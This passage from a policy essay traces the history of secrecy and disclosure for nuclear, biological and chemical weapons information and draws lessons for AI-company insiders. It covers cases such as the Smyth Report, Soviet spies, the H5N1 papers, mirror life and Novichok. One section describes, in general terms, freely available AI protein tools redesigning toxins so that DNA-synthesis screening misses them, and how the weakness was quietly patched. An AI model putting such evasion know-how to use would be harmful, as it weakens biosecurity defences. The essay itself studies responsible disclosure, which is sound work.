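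German scientists later mismeasured the same quantity and gave up on carbon. They turned to a much scarcer material and never had enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), on its own study, concludes more cautiously that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because that project was far behind for other reasons.

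In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, not realizing that their work was connected with fission, published a finding that pointed towards plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee approved harmless papers and withheld the rest, promising eventual publication and credit. Within a few weeks it controlled everything American scientists published on fission, without government help.

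The plan worked in 1940 partly because France was falling to the German army and few people still thought the danger remote. It also restricted less than Szilard had wanted in 1939. The idea of a chain reaction was already public, and Breit's committee protected particular measurements and methods. Withholding the data can therefore be worthwhile even after an idea hazard has spread.

Scientists still published some useful work. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, published a way to calculate how much material a bomb would need, though he had wondered whether he should. Two Soviet physicists based their own calculation on his paper, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

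### Flerov notices the missing papers

The success of Breit's committee also made the secrecy noticeable. In early 1942 Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover a form of fission, noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

Flerov was right, but it is unclear whether his letter alone would have made a difference, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books. Soviet intelligence had already obtained a secret British report in the autumn of 1941 that concluded a bomb was feasible, but Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted it. A gap in the journals would have been much harder to fake than a document, so it may have helped make the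 stolen report believable.

According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history, German physicists also suspected that the Allies had a project but heard only rumours. Silence is therefore an attention hazard mainly when it is sudden and readers know what should be there. An AI developer that has published little for years reveals little by withholding one more paper. But if a developer's safety team published monthly and then stopped just before a launch, rivals and journalists would wonder why.

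### The Smyth Report

In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, a general account of how it had made the bomb. In it, the physicist Henry Smyth argued that citizens are responsible for national policy and can decide it wisely only if they are informed. He wrote for engineers and scientists, who could then explain the weapon to everyone else. In an account published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, Smyth recalled that President Truman approved the release on the advice of his secretary of war and others, including General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project.

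The army had a different motive, which was to limit what thousands of scientists could say once the war ended. According to the foreword to Smyth's report, the book contains all the scientific information that can safely be released, and anyone who discloses more faces penalties under the Espionage Act. Groves allowed the report to give the broad outline, including which methods of producing bomb material had worked, because he thought people could soon piece it together from newspapers. Critics at the time objected that the outline was the valuable part, since anyone who followed it would discover the details along the way.

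Soviet scientists read the book closely. Between the first printing and the commercial edition a few weeks later, the Manhattan Project had removed one sentence about an unexpected problem that had nearly stopped the large plutonium reactors. The Russian translators said they had used the commercial edition, but in 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found the missing sentence in their text, word for word. The translators had evidently compared the two editions, and the deletion may only have drawn their attention to the sentence. A company that quietly edits a published safety report also risks drawing attention to what it removes.

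It is hard to say how much time the book saved. The New York Review of Books mentions it alongside the stolen documents as having helped the Soviets choose between possible routes to a bomb. Igor Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet project, had already seen much better material from spies. But he had to hide that material from most of his staff, so a published book they could all discuss was probably useful even where it contained nothing new to him.

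### How much time did the spies save?

Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, worked on the theory of the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed it. In June 1945, he gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a nineteen-year-old physicist at the laboratory, had approached Soviet agents in November 1944, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed on information. According to OSTI, none of the three knew about the others.

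Each of the three could have thought that he alone was deciding whether the Soviet Union would learn the secret. Hall said decades later that he had been concerned about the balance of power. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, is somewhat suspicious of this explanation and thinks ego may have played a large part. Because the three acted separately, the Soviet Union could also check their reports against each other. Hall's reports were less detailed than Fuchs's but helped confirm them, which was valuable to a government that feared a trap.

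Estimates of the time saved are fairly close together. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to a newspaper report headed *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Flerov said the spies in general saved one or two years at most, an interviewer recalls in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). The Department of Energy's history estimates that all the espionage together saved 12 to 18 months or more, and History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Holloway believes the stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

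The historian John Earl Haynes sees a larger effect. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, he says the Soviets avoided all the American dead ends and needed only a fraction of the time, money and staff. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can give a reliable figure, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the documents and repeated the work themselves. The bomb they tested in 1949 was almost the same as the American one, but they could have copied the design and still spent most of their time producing the material for it.

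Holloway's account supports this, because it describes the work of finding and mining uranium, which no document could have replaced. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would find enough uranium. Earlier that year two of its physicists had found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reportedly said that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project in some way, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

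Stalin received detailed reports for years without giving the Soviet bomb project much priority. In May 1945 the project's leaders asked for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin made the project a crash programme. Secret proof that a bomb was possible had interested his scientists, but he committed the country's resources only after the Americans had used one.

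Something similar happened with the hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with work on it in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would build the bomb. Beria at once asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them within weeks. Truman had disclosed no method, and Soviet scientists already thought such a weapon was probably possible, so Beria learned only that the United States had decided to build it. An insider at an AI company should therefore be careful about revealing a plan such as "we are putting everything into this", because it could alarm a foreign government more than a test score would.

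### Secret from the moment of creation

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, revised in 1954, established a category of secrets called restricted data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to generate energy. Restricted data is secret from the start and stays secret until the government decides to release it, whereas other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. According to Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, the Manhattan Project already treated its information this way, and nobody thought much about the principles until officials began to consider what they could declassify.

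The rule covers technology developed by private parties as well as by the government, according to *Born secret*, an encyclopedia article on the doctrine. A physicist with no security clearance may therefore be forbidden to publish her own discovery. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, government lawyers argued that the rule gave officials time to assess an idea before it spread.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, tested the doctrine when it planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, had pieced the account together from interviews and unclassified sources. He wanted to show that official secrecy mostly kept the American public out of the debate about nuclear weapons. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the government offered to rewrite the article without the restricted data, and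 the magazine refused.

The government sued, and Judge Warren blocked the article (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979). He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a weapon takes the resources of a state, but thought it could help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would restrict its freedom for a time, while wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* describes the case as one of the few in American history in which a court has stopped a story from being published.

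The ban lasted six months and nineteen days. During that time, a researcher found secret weapons reports that the government had mistakenly put on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter setting out much the same ideas as Morland's, and a Wisconsin newspaper printed it. The government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published its article that autumn, and no higher court decided whether the doctrine is constitutional.

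The lawsuit did some of the damage it was meant to prevent. Before it, Morland was an amateur with a theory that might have been wrong. Officials swore in court that his article contained real secrets. This showed readers that he was on the right track, and the publicity encouraged others to try to work out the same secrets.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Twelve years before Morland finished his article, an American weapons laboratory had already tested how far secrecy could protect the design of an ordinary atomic bomb. Five countries had the bomb by the end of 1964, and the government wanted to know how easily an "Nth" country could design its own. In the spring of 1964, the laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design one. Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. None of the three had worked on weapons, and they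 could use only public information.

The two men had no workshop, so they described the experiments they wanted in writing, and experienced weapons scientists worked out what would have happened and sent back the results. They chose the harder of the two known types of bomb because the easier one would have done little to prove their ability. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a complete design, which the laboratory's experts judged credible. Dobson later recalled a senior colleague telling him that the bomb would have produced an explosion about as large as the one at Hiroshima.

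This was twenty-one years after Hiroshima, so the physicists knew that a bomb was possible and roughly what kinds had worked. By then governments had also published a great deal of nuclear physics to promote civilian power. The physicists received accurate answers from the best experts in the world, without the cost and delay of real experiments, and a real country would have had neither advantage. The experiment therefore shows that after two decades secrecy no longer kept the design from capable newcomers, but not that two people could have produced it in 1945 or built anything in 1966. The main obstacle to building a bomb was getting the material.

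### Vanunu's warning

Unlike Fuchs and Hall, who told a foreign government, Mordechai Vanunu told the public, so his case is much closer to that of an AI insider. Howard Morland, commenting on Wellerstein's essay, counts Vanunu among the leakers who suffered severely for their disclosures, and argues that the most important secrets are those a government keeps from its own public.

Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona. Israel would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. Before he left in 1985, he smuggled in a camera and took about sixty photographs, including some of a hidden underground plant that separated plutonium. He brought them to the *Sunday Times* in London the following year. His account of the plant's output implied that Israel had enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought.

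The newspaper was cautious because it had published forged diaries of Adolf Hitler three years earlier. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked on the British bomb, questioned Vanunu at length, and Theodore Taylor, a former American weapons designer, examined the evidence. Both found it convincing. The paper also put the claims to the Israeli embassy, which denied them. These checks served much the same purpose as METR's later investigation at OpenAI.

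The checks took weeks, and Vanunu was in danger throughout. An Israeli agent posing as an American tourist persuaded him to fly to Rome, where other agents drugged him and shipped him to Israel. He disappeared on 30 September, five days before the article came out. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage. He spent more than 11 of those years in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, Israel has barred him from leaving the country and from speaking to foreigners without permission.

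No country is known to have built a bomb with what Vanunu revealed. Israel's neighbours already suspected that it had one, and those that wanted their own still had to obtain uranium or plutonium. His disclosure changed outsiders' estimates of the arsenal's size but not Israeli policy. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and it has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vanunu had enough proof to be believed, but the people he convinced had no power over the programme, and the governments that might have pressed Israel chose not to.

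### Where the comparison breaks down

Every atomic bomb needs its own supply of scarce material. After Fuchs handed over his description of the bomb, the Soviet Union still needed four years and hundreds of thousands of workers to make one. Training AI also requires a scarce input, chips. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a forum post on a history of the hydrogen bomb, compares today's AI race with the early Cold War because the leading laboratories leak some of their secrets and computing power is a major bottleneck. The comparison works fairly well for people who learn only an idea or a training method, because they still need chips to use it.

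The comparison with nuclear secrets fails for the weights of a finished model, because a thief can copy them like any other file, while a country that stole a bomb design still had to build the bomb. Historians' estimates that espionage saved the Soviet bomb program one or two years are therefore a poor guide to the harm from leaked weights, which could let a rival catch up in a day.

Even for ideas, secrecy probably delays rivals less in AI than it did with the bomb. Wellerstein explains that the better-informed generals hoped secrecy would make the bomb slower and more expensive for the Soviet Union to build, but never expected to keep it from the Soviets forever. In AI, strong rivals have recently trailed the frontier by months. But a few months may be all that software makers need to repair the flaws a new model has found, whereas no amount of time would have produced a defence against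 the atomic bomb.

Another difference is that the government owned the Manhattan Project and could vet its scientists and read their letters, whereas private companies develop frontier AI. Their staff are international and often move to competitors, and much of the underlying research is already public. To impose similar secrecy on AI, a government would have to take control of work it does not own.

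Some people have suggested similar secrecy for AI research. The investor Marc Andreessen said in December 2024 that officials in the Biden administration had told him they could classify areas of AI mathematics, as earlier governments had done with physics. He was describing private meetings, and the administration published no such plan. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Such a programme would presumably bring much of the research under government secrecy, as Leopold Aschenbrenner had wanted, though the commission did not propose a new law on restricted data.

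Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang criticised this approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that China would not stand by while the United States built a decisive advantage, and that a project of that size would be too conspicuous to hide. Stalin's reaction to Hiroshima and to Truman's announcement supports the first point. The three still wanted companies to guard their model weights closely, which does not require a new category of secret.

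In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement that goes further than classification. It would prohibit some research into more powerful AI instead of controlling who may read the results. This avoids the main objection to secret programmes, that a few people continue the dangerous work where nobody else can see it. But it would be difficult to enforce, because one person can begin to improve an algorithm with a small experiment, and inspectors would have no physical material like uranium to count.

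An AI version of restricted data would leave the employee in the hypothetical case much worse off. Her results would be secret as soon as the testers wrote them down. She could not tell a hospital that a model breaks into networks like the hospital's, even if her employer had no objection. A hobbyist who discovered the same ability in a model already on sale would also be bound, as Morland was. Lawmakers could limit the damage by restricting only weights, training methods and unrepaired flaws, and by letting staff report everything else to regulators and Congress.

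## What do biology and chemical weapons show about warning without instructing?

Someone with perfect instructions for a nuclear bomb still needs uranium or plutonium. Biology has fewer such bottlenecks, because organisms copy themselves and companies make DNA to order. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that information, more than materials, is becoming the field's main security concern. Unwritten laboratory skill is still a serious barrier. Even so, scientists have had to decide several times how to warn of a danger without explaining how to create it.

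### The al-Qaeda memo

After American forces entered Afghanistan in 2001, *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed that they came from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. The files included a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of the group's leaders, had sent Atef in April 1999 after reading most of a book on biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", and that the enemy kept voicing concern about how easy such weapons were to make. The two men started a small biological programme the following month.

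Pita and Gunaratna (2010), in *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*, suggest that Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little of a biological agent an attacker would need to devastate Washington. He revealed no secret, but if his warning gave al-Qaeda the idea, it was a clear example of an attention hazard.

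The message deserves some weight because it was private and so wasn't meant to impress or mislead Western readers. But Zawahiri was recommending a project to a colleague, and the enemy's fear of a weapon is a good argument for acquiring it, so he may have exaggerated how much that fear had influenced him. Former CIA director George Tenet gave a different account, in which al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The year before Zawahiri wrote, Osama bin Laden had also declared that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) describes these weapons as a longstanding al-Qaeda ambition.

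So the warnings may have directed a willing group towards one kind of weapon, but they probably did not create the wish to kill on that scale. Lewis and colleagues go further and state that American concern about bioterrorism prompted the programme, but one message seems too little evidence for that. They also give the older example of Japan, which took the Western powers' public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as a sign that the weapons were useful, and developed its own.

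The attention did not lead to a working weapon. According to Pita and Gunaratna, al-Qaeda's programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the first scientist the group hired failed to obtain what he needed. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and equipment and also failed with biological weapons.

Zawahiri said he was attracted by the claim that the weapons were easy to make. Hospitals and vaccine makers could have prepared without hearing that claim on television. But officials stress how easy an attack would be because it persuades people to pay for defences, and Cohen might have had less effect without his bag of sugar. An insider at an AI company is similarly tempted to say that anyone with a laptop could use what she has seen. She does better to leave that out if the public can act without knowing it.

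### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals in a laboratory. H5N1 has killed many of the people known to have caught it, but rarely passes between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who works in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar conclusion through a different experiment. The American government had funded both projects, and the teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

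That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, recommended that the journals remove key details. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the board was worried about bioterrorism and an accidental release. The board could not compel the journals, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) agreed with it and both journals waited. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant* explains that selected scientists were to receive the full versions. But no system existed for choosing them, and officials struggled to design one.

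In February 2012 a panel convened by the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full, MDedge reports. The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. Its members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further review and revision, according to the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The papers appeared in May and June.

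The board had considered the revised papers, advice from influenza experts, unpublished data on the disease and security information. NIH (2012) explained that the results would directly help people who monitor influenza and did not appear to enable misuse that would endanger the public. These monitors were the main defenders to gain, since they could watch for similar changes in wild viruses. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as an adversary here, because secrecy about a natural virus makes it harder to notice when the virus becomes more dangerous.

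Both the papers and the evidence had changed by March, so the votes don't show that the December recommendation was a mistake. Even then, six members objected to publishing Fouchier's paper. Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because an attack on that scale would be rare anyway. Lewis and colleagues consider the arguments for and against publication largely unresolved.

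The restriction failed for practical reasons as well. By December the Malta talk had already shown that the experiment was possible, so the board could protect only the data. The dispute then made the papers famous. Lewis and colleagues warn that such public disputes advertise the information and show attackers which approaches experts fear most. They also mention that the Dutch government tried to control the work through its export rules, which critics have called inappropriate for biology. Scientists temporarily paused this type of research, and the US government began to vet proposals before funding them, while there were still no results to suppress.

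### The botulinum sequence

In 2013 two papers by researchers in California reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. Scientists normally put the genetic sequence of such a discovery in a public database. The researchers asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to let them withhold it, though no government board required this, and the journal agreed because there was no treatment yet.

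Withholding the sequence was a reasonable precaution, but it also denied access to most of the people who could have worked on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained samples of the bacteria, they found that the toxin resembled known types much more closely than the first papers had suggested, and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. By then, another group of researchers had already published the sequence, at the end of 2014.

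For about a year, the public knew that scientists had reported an untreatable toxin, but most laboratories lacked the information to check the claim. The announcement could have interested an attacker and was of little use to defenders. Lewis and colleagues think the toxin would at worst have become a new weapon of terror, not a cause of global catastrophe, because earlier weapons programmes had struggled to spread even very lethal toxins. They conclude that limited disclosure would probably have done more good than harm.

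Paul Keim, who had chaired the NSABB during the bird flu dispute, wrote a commentary on the reassessment. He accepted that scientists should reduce the risk of misuse, but argued that they also have a duty to let others work on countermeasures. He called it unethical to obstruct competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial reasons. A laboratory that alone holds a sequence has a head start on everyone else, whatever its motives, as does an AI company that withholds a dangerous result. A sensible compromise would have been to give the sequence quickly to several laboratories with no stake in the original claim.

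### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In February 2019 about thirty biologists and ethicists, none of them immunologists, met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the National Science Foundation, and making such bacteria was one of their favourites. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, recalls in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) that everybody thought the idea was cool.

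Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to study the risks around the same time with money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. He came to fear that mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants whose immune systems would not recognise them. In February 2022 he described his reasoning to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, over dinner, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman hoped so too, and consulted leading ecologists and immunologists he knew. According to Ornes, none of them could reassure him.

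By late 2023 these conversations had become an organised attempt to prove the fear wrong. The participants included people who had wanted to build mirror bacteria, such as Kate Adamala, who had shared a grant for early work on the technology. She and Glass both changed their minds. The attempt was a good safeguard against the unilateralist's curse because it gave several people with a professional interest in the technology a chance to find errors before anyone went public.

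In the second half of 2024 the group also briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. In December, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) published their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They estimated that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody be allowed to try to make them and that funders refuse to pay for such work, but wanted most research on individual mirror molecules to continue.

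They could not have achieved this with a private warning. They acknowledged in the technical report that publishing it would draw attention to something destructive. But they expected that well-meaning scientists would eventually make mirror bacteria if nobody objected, and that malicious groups would find it extremely difficult without those scientists' help. The warning therefore most needed to reach researchers and funders around the world. The general idea was also already public, since chemists had briefly pointed out the danger in 1992 and *Wired* had discussed it in 2010.

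Publishing so much still carried some risk. The scientists described the technical barriers and how progress might remove them, which could also help someone plan the work. George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the 38 authors, said a sufficiently mischievous person could start from what scientists had already published, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. His comment suggests the barriers may be lower than his colleagues thought. It also weakens the case for secrecy, because the work he meant was already in print.

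Other scientists doubt the danger itself. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, expects mirror bacteria to compete poorly with ordinary ones and questioned raising an alarm so far in advance. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China worries that broad restrictions would block useful medical research. Nobody can yet settle the disagreement, because the most direct test would be to make the organism.

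The warning has already influenced institutions. Ornes reports that UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders will not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. The warning also gave defenders time to act before the technology exists, which they seldom have. An insider at an AI company usually learns of a capability only after a model has it. But if she sees a plan to train a model in a way she considers dangerous, her position is closer to Esvelt's, and she could likewise ask a few well-chosen experts to prove her wrong.

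### AI-designed proteins

Companies that make DNA to order screen each request for parts of toxins or dangerous viruses. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biology. They found that freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the screening software usually failed to recognise it. They tested this only on computers and did not make the proteins, so they could only predict which redesigned proteins would still be harmful. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* similarly advises taking as few steps as possible towards a real hazard when demonstrating a weakness.

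Horvitz and Wittmann shared a draft with a few trusted people. The Tech (2025) reports that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, arrived at the workshop holding the paper and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it. They followed the practice of computer security rather than academic biology and contacted the companies whose software had failed. According to Wittmann, the main screening systems had a first fix within a week or two.

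The researchers then spent months testing the repair on 72 proteins. In July 2024 they told an international association of more than 40 DNA-synthesis companies and other organisations about the weakness and where to get the updated software. A preliminary version of the paper appeared that December, and *Science* published the final version, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), in October 2025. Most defenders therefore had access to the repair well before the public knew about the weakness.

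The team found it much harder to decide what to publish. Some advisers told them never to share such information, while others said defences would be impossible without it. When they submitted the paper without its most sensitive details, the reviewers asked to see some of those details. Wittmann estimated that this part of the work took between a year and a half and two years, according to Microsoft Research.

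They settled on tiered access, in which different readers get different amounts of detail. Anyone can read the paper. A non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), reviews requests for the rest, which it holds in three tiers:

- the redesigned sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the software caught
- the computer code

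Applicants need a reason for wanting the data, and either an affiliation with a recognisable institution or a good reason for not having one. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, and they can reply. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said on the Microsoft Research podcast that the team chose what to restrict by asking how much easier each item would make an attacker's work, compared with using the public tools. As a result, the final paper contains more information than the preliminary version. She thought the data also made the paper more convincing than earlier warnings, many of which had left out evidence for fear of creating a hazard.

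No leak from the restricted tiers is known, but the system is new. It can't stop a skilled person from repeating the work with the same free tools, so it mainly protects against people who would need the finished material. The repair also won't last indefinitely. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, said the AI tools in the study were already two years old when the paper came out, and he would like someone to repeat the exercise every six months.

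### Pasechnik and Alibek

The scientists in these four cases worked in the open, and nobody threatened them with prison for describing their results. Vladimir Pasechnik took a much greater risk. He directed a research institute in Leningrad in Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that did much of the work of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. In October 1989 Pasechnik defected to Britain during a trip to France and told British intelligence what he knew. Western governments had suspected that a programme existed but had not realised how large it was.

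They kept his information secret. In 1990 Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush raised the subject privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reforms they did not want to endanger. British and American officials visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts hid or denied most of what mattered. One host was Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director. He moved to the United States the following year and told the American government about the programme, including the deception.

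Telling governments let Pasechnik and Alibek give specialists technical information that would have been reckless to print, which the specialists could use to ask better questions and prepare defences. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end, though the collapse of the Soviet Union probably mattered more than either man's evidence. But Russia never let Western inspectors into its military biological laboratories, so outsiders could not confirm that everything had stopped.

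Alibek told his story publicly in 1998 and published a memoir, *Biohazard*, in 1999. The events he described were several years old by then, and readers could understand the scale of the Soviet programme without learning how to repeat it. Specialists disputed some of his more alarming claims about what its scientists had achieved. Most readers couldn't judge those claims, because the evidence needed to settle the matter was either secret in the West or inaccessible in Russia.

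### Mirzayanov and the chemical formulas

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the main Soviet institute for chemical weapons, went to the press instead. His job had included making sure that foreign spies could not detect traces of the institute's work. He learned that the institute had developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichoks, and that the work was continuing while his government negotiated a treaty to ban chemical weapons. His first article, published in October 1991, attracted little notice. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, published a second in *Moscow News*.

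In the articles they said that the programme existed and that the government had been dishonest about it, but they left out the chemistry. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov that October for revealing state secrets. He spent time in prison, and foreign scientists and politicians protested on his behalf. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1994, and he later emigrated to the United States. Up to this point, he had warned the public while revealing almost nothing a poisoner could use.

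Mirzayanov made a different decision in 2008 and included chemical structures of some of the agents in his memoir, *State Secrets*. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. But its system of declarations and inspections relies heavily on lists of particular chemicals, and these agents weren't on them. Mirzayanov said he wanted to make governments add them. He argued that secrecy mainly protected the people who had made the weapons, and that terrorists couldn't produce the agents without experts and a proper laboratory.

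Critics thought he took an unnecessary risk. The world had known about the programme for sixteen years, so the structures added little to the warning, and he could have given them privately to governments and to the international body that enforces the convention. Publication also drew attention to a class of weapon that most people had forgotten. The American government seems to have worried about this, since it told its representatives in a diplomatic cable, later leaked, to avoid discussing the book.

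A further objection emerged in 2018, after someone used one of the agents to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but the poison later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Britain blamed Russia, as did Mirzayanov. Russian officials denied it and argued that other countries could have made the poison using Mirzayanov's book. The argument was weak, because knowing a chemical's structure isn't enough to make it, and few laboratories could have produced the agent safely. Still, his disclosure had made it slightly harder to hold accountable the state he had tried to expose.

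The convention's members added the agents to the list in November 2019, as Mirzayanov had asked, though the poisoning, rather than his book, seems to have prompted them. In his favour, the lists are public, so governments had to describe the chemicals in order to control them, and they released some of the kind of information they had wished he would withhold. That doesn't fully justify him, because governments, unlike him, could tell laboratories and inspectors what to do with the information as they released it. His articles of 1991 and 1992 seem much easier to defend than the technical part of his book.

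### Three principles, tested against the cases

Lewis and colleagues recommend that scientists anticipate hazards before they do the work, estimate how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. They wrote before the warnings about mirror life and AI-designed proteins, so those two cases are a fairer test of their advice than the cases they used to develop it.

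| Case | Who decided | What the public did not get | What defenders gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers | Advisory board and journals | Key details, for about six months | Little until publication, then better monitoring |
| Botulinum toxin | Authors and journal | The sequence, for about a year | Little, and it slowed independent checks |
| Mirror life | Scientists who might have built it | The group's concerns, for almost three years | Time to test the argument and brief governments |
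| AI-designed proteins | Authors, then *Science* and IBBIS | The weakness for over a year, and some data indefinitely | Repaired screening before publication |

The mirror life case is the strongest evidence for anticipating hazards early, because researchers could give up the project before their careers or a company's income depended on it. The bird flu dispute also supports this, since the board first considered the papers after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had announced his result. Anticipation has limits, however, because Horvitz and Wittmann set out to find a weakness and still needed well over a year to decide how to publish it.

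Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle to estimate how much a disclosure helps an attacker. The hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to reveal, and it may be a laboratory technique rather than a striking result. They also advise considering who the attackers are. If there are only a few sophisticated attackers, they probably already know a fact that is easy to discover, but if there are many unsophisticated ones, not knowing that fact may be what stops them.

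Lewis and colleagues discuss a case from 2001, when Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations altered a mouse virus and found that it killed vaccinated animals. Some people feared that others could do the same to smallpox. The Australian government thought publication was safer, partly because another group might otherwise create something similar without realising the danger. Publication also encouraged work on drugs, so that people would not have to rely on a vaccine alone. But Lewis and colleagues think the argument for disclosure had to be stronger than it did for botulinum toxin, because the worst outcome would have been far worse.

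Lewis and colleagues' advice on uncertainty is harder to follow. They recommend caution when nobody knows how serious a hazard is, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. The Californian researchers were cautious in this way, which delayed the discovery that an existing treatment worked. Lewis and colleagues partly address this problem by adding that information which clarifies a hazard is very valuable. An insider who is unsure how dangerous a capability is should restrict access to the evidence, but make sure that somebody independent can see it soon.

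The protein study is better evidence for their advice on disclosure than any of their own cases. The researchers told the screening companies about the weakness and gave them the repair and enough data to test it. They gave the public a convincing account without the finished material. The NSABB had wanted something similar for bird flu in 2011, but it had no organisation like IBBIS to decide who could see the full papers. The method also depended on knowing whom to warn, which was possible because a few dozen companies make most synthetic DNA. Critics of mirror life had no such short list, so they had to address everybody.

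## What happened when hacking capabilities were disclosed or leaked?

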